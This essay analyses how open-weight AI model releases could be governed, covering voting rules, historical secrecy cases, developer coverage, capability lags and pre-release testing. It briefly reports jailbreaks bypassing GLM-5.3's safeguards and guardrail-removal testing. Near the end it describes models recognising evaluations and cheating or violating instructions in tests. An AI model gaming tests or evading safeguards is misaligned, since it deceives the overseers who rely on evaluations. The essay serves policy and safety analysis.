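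Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little damage, because later trials are meant to find the side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. Open release has no equivalent of these later trials, since nobody can recall the weights.

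### The opposite mistake

Letting any member of the group veto a release makes harmful releases less likely, but it can also block most beneficial ones. If each of nine members independently has a 0.1 probability of mistaking a beneficial release for a harmful one, at least one will object 61 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one member can block an action rather than take it, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

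The developer can apply again after a wrong refusal, but the delay still does harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this harm by considering who can get a similar model another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights or use a comparable foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains security software may have no such option. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed figures, not measurements, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43, so withholding the model gives those adversaries a head start.

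The same analysis is less favourable to release when the danger comes from amateurs, who probably include most lone attackers. Amateurs have almost no other way to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. Withholding a model therefore delays them more than it delays a hostile state, at least until somebody else publishes an equivalent.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

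The figure of 0.09 per cent holds only if the members' errors are independent, which is unlikely among AI developers. They hire from the same universities, read the same research and run many of the same tests, so a flaw in a standard test can cause all of them to miss the same danger.

Suppose that in half of all cases the nine members rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the other half they judge independently. The majority then approves a harmful release about 5 per cent of the time, more than 50 times as often as when they always judge independently. If each member can decide alone to publish, the chance that somebody does so falls from 61 to about 36 per cent, because a shared verdict gives the group one chance of error instead of nine. If the members always reached the same verdict, every rule would fail 10 per cent of the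 time, so voting would not help.

A shared bias can make a majority vote less reliable than a single member's judgement. If competition makes each developer 60 per cent likely to misjudge a harmful release as safe, the majority will misjudge it 73 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, and they expect voting to reduce bias only when people's biases are at least partly independent. A vote among companies that all profit from publishing would not meet that condition.

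Members also know different things. The developer understands its own model best, and a government may have secret intelligence about who is looking for weapons. If one member knows of a decisive test result and the other eight don't, a majority vote will probably overrule the only member who is right. Members should therefore share what they know before they vote, but some of it may be too dangerous to circulate, and people often disagree even when they have all the facts.

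### The fission papers, 1939–1940

In early 1939 several laboratories were testing whether a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. If it released enough to split other atoms, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results to themselves. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct how close Szilard came to succeeding.

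Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered the proposal with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and secrecy went against scientific morality. By Szilard's account, Fermi later said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future results. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep such a secret, but he complied with the plan. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

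Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not agree to withhold its results. It had reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish now. He believed in open science, and the team feared losing credit and research money to rivals who published first. Its members also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew had been proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. They had probably also seen a news release that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced the main result.

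On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons for each atom split, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The physicists at Columbia had given up on secrecy by then. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started research programmes.

One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the theory predicts. But Fermi and Bohr, like Joliot, thought a bomb unlikely, so a vote on whether the results were dangerous might well have favoured publication. Szilard's plan nearly worked because people who doubted the danger still agreed to wait, and it failed partly because the French had no reason to trust that the others would wait.

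A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, making it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare material that they never had enough of. In June, however, two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain.

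Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee promised to publish withheld papers later with their original dates, so authors would keep the credit. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American fission researchers published, without government involvement.

Breit succeeded in one country, while German troops were overrunning France. Physicists also needed journal editors to reach their readers, and those editors could refuse to print a paper. AI developers can put weights online without anyone's approval, so an agreement would have to create a similar checkpoint.

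### The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

In the second case, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US government asked a formal review board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to assess both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. The board could only make recommendations. As Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had no legal authority over the journals.

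In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals and researchers agreed, although *Science* insisted on a plan for giving those details to scientists who needed them. The two lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year.

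The agreement to withhold the details did not last. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) names only two participants who disagreed: Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research.

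The board met again in March to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought that Fouchier's paper would not make misuse possible in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that it would enable misuse directly and immediately, and that the public health benefits would come later.

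Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. He resisted at first, but publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June (CIDRAP News, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*).

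Fouchier's paper received 12 of 18 votes, which would have been just enough under a two-thirds rule, but a three-quarters rule or a veto would have stopped it. The December decision was unanimous, so no voting rule would have changed it. The board reversed that decision because the authors had supplied new information and the compromise was no longer workable. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to distribute the withheld details, so the board could no longer expect them to reach the scientists who needed them. A body that reviews AI models would face the same difficulty if it could only approve or refuse open release and nobody had arranged access for trusted researchers.

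Whoever organizes the meeting can also influence the result. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had planned a one-sided agenda. He added that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. CIDRAP News, whose publisher was Osterholm, described the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). The NIH rejected the charge and said he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

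### Comparing the rules

The table shows how often nine members would make each kind of mistake if their errors were independent and each member was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each developer decides alone) | 61% | almost never |
| 5 (majority) | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 (two-thirds) | 0.006% | 0.8% |
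| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 (any member can veto) | almost never | 61% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful model than to block a beneficial one. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, requiring six votes instead of five makes sense when a harmful release does more than nine times as much damage as wrongly blocking a beneficial one. The ratio must be more than 729 to justify going from six votes to seven, and nearly five million to justify going from eight to nine. A ratio in the hundreds or thousands is plausible if a harmful release could start a pandemic and a wrongful block delays a useful model by a year. That favours requiring six or seven votes out of nine, and makes a veto hard to justify on these grounds. Voters may all make the same mistake, which none of these thresholds would catch, so a higher threshold gives less extra protection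 than the table suggests.

The mildest rule lets the developer decide after consulting others. It is quick, companies would accept it most easily, and it leaves the decision with the people who know the model best. A careful developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, by asking what it would believe if every other developer had considered the same release and decided against it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the action's value, but one of four decision-makers should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents alike. However, it is difficult for a company to be this cautious about its own product while its rivals are publishing theirs.

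Majority voting is familiar, and one eccentric member can't decide the result. But it treats releasing a harmful model and blocking a good one as equally serious mistakes. Requiring two-thirds of members to approve a release reflects the greater damage from a harmful one, though it also lets four members out of nine block a good one. States may insist on a veto because they don't want others to make decisions about their security. But a member could use a veto to hold up a competitor's model or win concessions on an unrelated issue.

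The last option is an independent panel whose members gain nothing from the release. Competition should bias them less, and they can examine confidential evidence that rival companies would not show one another. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* calls for independent risk evaluation of models suspected of being able to help create weapons of mass destruction. Expertise can make up for a panel's small size. If five panellists are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority of them approves a harmful release about 0.12 per cent of the time, close to the rate for nine developers who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. The panel needs a secure budget and control of its own agenda, or the people who organize its meetings may acquire the influence that Osterholm complained about.

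A panel that needs a two-thirds vote to approve release looks like the best choice for the few models that might let a small group cause mass casualties. If the panel rejects a model, the developer should be able to apply again with new evidence. Consultation is probably enough for less dangerous models.

A narrow rule also answers the best-known objection to the theory, that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in societies that were too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. The successes of mavericks are a reason not to demand conformity in science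 or journalism as a whole, but a weak reason to let one company publish something that might help to start a pandemic.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a vote among those able to carry out the action, since they are usually easy to identify. For AI, the voters would be developers of comparable models. This would exclude nearly everyone whom a mistake could kill. It would also exclude anyone who could have built such a model but thought it too dangerous, so the voters would lean towards release from the start.

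Governments would bring intelligence about attackers and the legal power to enforce a refusal, and some answer to voters. But governments may also want to protect their own AI companies. Scientists who don't depend on developers for money or data would be more likely to notice an error that developers share. The US biosecurity board had 25 voting seats for experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and non-voting seats for 15 federal agencies, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

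Civil society groups would know less about the technology, but part of the decision isn't technical. During the bird flu dispute, Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told CIDRAP News that what counts as safe enough is "a values question for society". An expert can estimate the chance of an attack, but has no special authority to say what chance other people should accept. Civil society members could also speak for the hospitals, small companies and researchers that lose out when a panel blocks a useful model.

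In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge and another of the six dissenters, combines several of these ideas by proposing a commission with its own staff, budget and agenda. Its voting members would reflect the public's interests as well as scientific and intelligence expertise, and all would have access to security information. The agency that had funded a piece of research could take only a limited part in discussing it. An AI agreement could similarly let the developer that wants to release a model present its evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

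A decision rule is harder to choose when one state or company intends to publish its model regardless of what the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, four of which promise to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth votes but will go ahead whatever the result. The four have good reason to exclude the fifth, because its vote would constrain them but not itself. However, excluding it does not stop it from publishing, and if its model is as capable as theirs, a vote by the four against release would not protect anyone.

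## Working out who has to agree

A holdout is a developer or state that could release a comparable model but stays out of the agreement. The damage it does depends mostly on when it releases its model. The members' restraint achieves almost nothing if a holdout releases its model two weeks after they could have released theirs, but a two-year gap gives everyone time to prepare.

This suggests a procedure for finding the smallest group whose agreement would matter. The first step is to choose a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply. The second is to estimate when each developer would first publish a model above that level if nobody stopped it. The public gets the capability on the earliest of these dates among developers that don't hold back, so one developer's restraint delays nothing unless every developer that would have published sooner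 also holds back. To delay a capability by six months, an agreement must include every developer that would publish within six months of the first one.

The list of developers then determines which governments have to take part. Companies that store or run models come last, because they can influence how people use published weights but can't stop developers from publishing them.

### What each party controls

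A developer decides whether and when to publish a model, and can weaken its dangerous skills first. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, said it had deliberately reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working cyberattack code before releasing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). These precautions may not be enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

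A government can forbid publication and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. A government's agreement also covers companies founded later, unlike an agreement among today's developers. Some governments have further influence through computing power. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a country's share of computing power is a poor guide to how much its agreement matters, since the strongest open-weight models come from China.

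Model repositories and inference providers control how easily ordinary users can find and run a model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model. The research group Epoch AI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 through Together, both of which are American companies. The US government therefore has some influence over how people use Chinese models, but not over whether they are released. That influence weakens as models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that these models match the performance of the most capable models at a given time within a year or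 less.

### The developers in late 2026

The first company that has to agree is Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model leads all open-weight models on the general index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Several other Chinese developers are close enough that an agreement with Moonshot alone would achieve little. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57 on a cybersecurity index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, both well above Kimi K3's 41. Z.ai has GLM-5.3, and Alibaba has Qwen3.8, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) counts among the most capable open-weight models. The phone maker Xiaomi is a newer competitor with MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

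In the United States, Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Meta sells access to its large Muse Wonder model and has published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and keeps its strongest models closed. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models, so the other three companies' open models must trail the frontier by even more than Ergo does.

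The main European developer to include is Mistral. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers smaller publishers elsewhere, including Cohere in Canada, Sarvam in India and Arcee, an American start-up that began releasing a large model in January. None of them needs to join at the start unless its models are approaching the threshold.

Anthropic and Google also belong on the list, although they keep their leading models closed. They and OpenAI could openly release a frontier model at any time, and open models lag behind closed ones only because these companies don't. An agreement that covered only companies with a record of open release would leave out those that could do the most damage if they began releasing their leading models.

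### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests and counting the days between the two. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The figure for Ergo was 177 days. The lag drops when someone releases a strong open model and then grows by a day each day, so the result depends on when researchers measure it.

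Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers compared the best open-weight model with the record of closed ones on an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher. The 5 per cent rule can count an open model as having caught up when it is probably still behind, which makes sense for a government worried about being caught unprepared.

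The choice of tests matters just as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on tests whose contents are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, an open model can score nearly as well as closed models on those tests but do worse on unpublished tasks, such as those a real attacker would set.

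The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2 per cent on cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. These scores come from a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

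AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that open weights from November performed about as well as a closed model from June, a lag of about five months.

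A fair estimate of the lag in early December is therefore about three months for general ability and four to seven months for cyber skills. Neither figure is a good guide to biology, where a release agreement would be most useful, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

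All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available to customers. Its developer may have had it for months by then, and may have stronger models it has never released. A dangerous capability therefore appears in the developer's laboratory earlier before its open release than the measured lag suggests, and governments would have more time to prepare if the developer warned them early.

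### Calculating the effect of holdouts

Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold today, the best Chinese open model will reach the same level in three months, and the best American open model will reach it in six. If every American developer withholds its model but Chinese developers don't, the public still gets the capability in three months, so American restraint alone causes no delay. Restraint by every Chinese developer would delay public access by three months, until the American model is released.

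The table extends this example. The figures of three and six months are close to Raschka's measurements for Moonshot and Amazon. The others are assumptions for illustration: four months for the next Chinese developer, eight for the next American one, ten for Mistral and 14 for the first developer anywhere else. Another assumption is that the closed developers keep their models closed.

| Who holds back | Who publishes first | Months until publication | Months gained |
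|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Moonshot | 3 | 0 |
| All American developers | Moonshot | 3 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Another Chinese developer | 4 | 1 |
| All Chinese developers | Amazon | 6 | 3 |
| All Chinese developers and Amazon | Another American developer | 8 | 5 |
| All Chinese and American developers | Mistral | 10 | 7 |
| All of these and Mistral | A developer elsewhere | 14 | 11 |

Restricting American developers gains no time by itself, but it adds four months once China has joined. Ion Stoica's doubt about such restrictions, which he expressed to Hall, is therefore well founded if the United States acts alone, but much less so if China restricts its own developers too. The table also shows why the first agreement could involve few governments but has to cover companies broadly. Two governments could gain seven of the eleven months, but leaving out one Chinese company could reduce the gain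 to a month or less.

Actual release dates are less regular than this. Ergo, released on 1 December, reached the level of Claude Fable 5, which dates from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that level on 4 November. If every Chinese developer had held back, the public would have waited at least 27 more days for an open model that good, and longer if another Chinese model had passed that level before Kimi. Three months is a reasonable average, but the delay for any single capability could be much shorter or longer.

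The calculation also treats each developer's release date as fixed, but the agreement could change it. American open-weight developers can study and build on Chinese models, so a Chinese pause might slow them too. But an American company might publish sooner if its Chinese competitors left the market to it.

The value of a three-month lag depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In cybersecurity, according to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models with similar abilities became public. In biology, three months might be enough for some companies to tighten their screening of DNA orders, but not to stockpile vaccines. An agreement aimed at biological weapons therefore needs a longer delay, which requires more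 members.

### Why the group will grow

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, within the margin of error of GPT-5's score of 150 the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

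If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a developer with 1/*m* of the original budget can reach that level after ln *m* / ln *k* years. For example, if a model above the threshold costs $300 million today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it would cost $100 million in a year, $33 million in two years and $11 million in three. Over those three years, the group able to afford one would grow from a few companies to a great many companies, universities and governments.

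A newcomer may not have to train a model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Franzen reports that its score on a test of practical computer work rose from 13 to 67 per cent. Z.ai attributed every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are public, so another organization with enough skill and computing power could attempt the same thing. A developer that nobody thought to include in the agreement could therefore turn an open model that is safely below the threshold today into one above it.

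Developers can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This gives closed developers a further role in an agreement, because they can limit how much of their models' output a competitor collects. Hedlin, however, wants leading closed developers to consider selling American open-weight developers the right to train on their models. Hedlin argues that strong American open models would make it easier for the United States and China to agree on standards, since both would be restricting something they have. That may be true, but such models would also make each government's restraint less effective by itself. If distillation cut the American lag in the example from six months to four, a Chinese pause would gain one month instead of three.

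An agreement should therefore name a capability threshold and a way to add members, not a fixed list of companies. Its members would also need to repeat the calculation after every important open release.

### States without frontier developers

Most of the world's governments don't need to sign an agreement for it to delay the release of a frontier model. Kenya or Peru can't hold back a model that nobody there has built. But a pathogen made with help from an American or Chinese model could kill people in either country, and a country with few hospitals and no vaccine industry might suffer more than the one where the developer is based. People who bear a risk have a reasonable claim to some say in it, whether or not they can control it.

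States without frontier developers also have reasons to limit restrictions. Open-weight models matter most to people who can't build their own models or don't want to depend on a foreign service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. A mass-casualty threshold would not affect models this small and specialized, but a badly drawn one could deny these states the best general models while the United States and China kept their own. They therefore have a strong interest both in preventing a disaster and in keeping restrictions narrow, which makes them useful judges of where to set the threshold.

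There are practical reasons to include them too. A developer that cannot publish at home could move to a country outside the agreement. As costs fall, some of these countries will have their own developers that can reach the threshold, and a government that helped write the rules should be more willing to apply them.

Flu virus sharing is a useful precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not get. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework under which manufacturers that receive samples provide vaccines, money or other benefits in return. But Indonesia had samples that others needed, and most states without frontier developers have no equivalent in AI.

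The main objection to including everyone is delay. Open models are months behind closed ones, and talks among more than 190 states could last for years. If each state could block a release, the panel that judges individual models would refuse nearly everything, for the same reason that nine members with vetoes refuse most good proposals. It would be better for the United States and China to start without waiting for the rest, and for other states to help set the threshold and appoint some of the panel. No single state could then veto a release, but the countries that share the risk would have some influence over how much of it the panel accepts.

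## Setting the danger threshold and testing a model before release

The people who vote on a release need a definition of "too dangerous" that different members can apply to the same model and get the same answer. They could base it on what the model can do, how much it adds to what people can already get, or how much computation went into training it. Each threshold has weaknesses, and even a good one needs a test that a developer can't pass by choosing favorable test conditions.

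### Choosing what to measure

An absolute threshold is a level of ability, such as enough skill to help someone with a basic biology degree produce a known pathogen. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nearly all the safety policies that leading developers have published contain triggers for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. But each company writes its own policy and decides how to apply it. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own policy.

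An absolute threshold has the advantage of staying fixed when competitors release new models, but it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed it. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. In August 2025 the best models, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one such test. That same summer, AI gave novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial no significant advantage on the main measure. A threshold set at expert-level troubleshooting would have stopped models that gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory.

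A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. An agreement must therefore say what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The panel may refuse every highly capable model if the developer has to prove safety, or approve one that nobody had time to examine if critics have to prove danger. A reasonable compromise is to list the tests in advance and pass a model only if it stays clearly below the danger threshold on all of them after a serious attempt to raise its scores.

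A marginal-risk threshold is based only on the risk that a release adds. If thousands of people already have an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects hardly anyone. But the result depends on what the model is compared with, and a developer that chooses its own comparison can usually find one that makes the added risk look small. For example, a developer may conclude that an open model adds no risk because a closed model has the same skills, even though criminals can't get the closed model without its guardrails and monitoring. The fair comparison is between the open model with its guardrails removed and the closed model as customers receive it.

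In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) switched off some of the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. This is the right way to measure how far Kimi K3 trailed the frontier, but it underestimates how much the release gave to people who could only use the public versions of the closed models, with their safeguards on.

Marginal risk also creates a bad incentive. One reckless release raises the baseline and gives every other developer an excuse to match it.

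Training computation is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on test questions. But computation is only loosely related to danger. The amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, so within a few years a model as capable as one that exceeds the limit today could be trained with well below the limit.

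A developer can also make an existing model more dangerous by training it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 this way from GLM-5.2, and the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A rule that counted only the original training run would have treated the two as the same model. A very large model could also exceed the limit but pose little biological risk because it never learned hazardous biology.

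Computation is useful as a quick filter for deciding which models need testing at all, and an agreement could use it together with general test scores. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and it would make little sense to test the smallest as thoroughly as the largest. Developers would then be barred from publishing any tested model that exceeded an absolute danger threshold, with a narrow exception based on marginal risk for a model no more dangerous than one already in wide circulation.

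### How small increases add up

If a panel judges each release by its marginal risk, many acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable one. If each release raises the risk by a share *r*, then after *n* releases the risk is (1 + *r*)^*n* times what it was. If the panel approves ten releases that each add 5 per cent, the risk rises by 63 per cent (1.05^10 = 1.63). After fifteen such releases, the risk has more than doubled.

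The later steps are also larger in absolute terms. If 1,000 deaths a year were expected at the start, the first release would add 50 and the tenth would add 78. In practice, most releases may add nothing and one may add a great deal, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures.

No one would notice a 5 per cent step either, because the laboratory trial with 153 people would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Ten developers could therefore each honestly report that their own model made no significant difference. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend means the threshold should change.

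A more definite rule would compare every new model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with its latest rivals. A total increase of 63 per cent is easier to detect than one of 5 per cent. If the members set the limit at 20 per cent above the baseline, three successive releases, each 5 per cent above the last, would bring the total increase to 15.8 per cent, which is within the limit. A fourth would bring it to 21.6 per cent and exceed the limit.

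Reaching the limit should trigger a review rather than an automatic ban. A single non-member could use up the whole allowance, and a ban would then punish members for what the non-member did. Better defences, such as wider screening of DNA orders, could also bring the total back down.

### Testing a model step by step

Testers should write down which attackers they are worried about before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer who has seen the results would be tempted to describe whichever attacker makes its model look safe. Medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The same model might be of no use to a person working alone on a laptop for a weekend but of great use to three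 biology graduates with a year to spare.

Testers first give the same tasks to the new model, the best open-weight models, the closed models available to customers, and people with only a search engine. Tse and colleagues would use the results to decide how much scrutiny the new model gets. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one about as capable would get a standard set of tests, and one far less capable would get only a simplified check. This saves effort, but it becomes unsafe as the best closed models improve. A model far less capable than the best closed models of 2028 could still be capable enough to help people make a pathogen, so an absolute threshold should override this relative scale.

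Specialists next test the worst case. They remove the guardrails from a copy of the model and train it further to find out how much dangerous ability a skilled adversary could get from it. This brings them closer to an upper bound on the worst the model can do than ordinary question-and-answer tests, which give only a lower bound.

How close testers come to finding a model's full capability depends on how hard they try. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, made from the same base, on 14 August. A team that spent a week altering GLM-5.2 in June would probably not have found an improvement that took Z.ai two months.

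Testers should ask what the most capable group likely to share its work could achieve with the model, because less skilled attackers can download what that group makes. They should also add a margin for techniques that people will invent after the release. Few attackers have Z.ai's skill and computers, which is a fair reason not to assume that level of resources when testing every model.

Outside auditors then examine the model, with full access to its weights and internal workings. An auditor who can only send questions through the developer's service can't repeat the worst-case test. Full access also helps with a newer problem: frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage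 attacks but, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. An auditor who saw only the final answers might mistake cheating for skill. The audit should take place on secure machines, because every extra copy of a dangerous model could be stolen.

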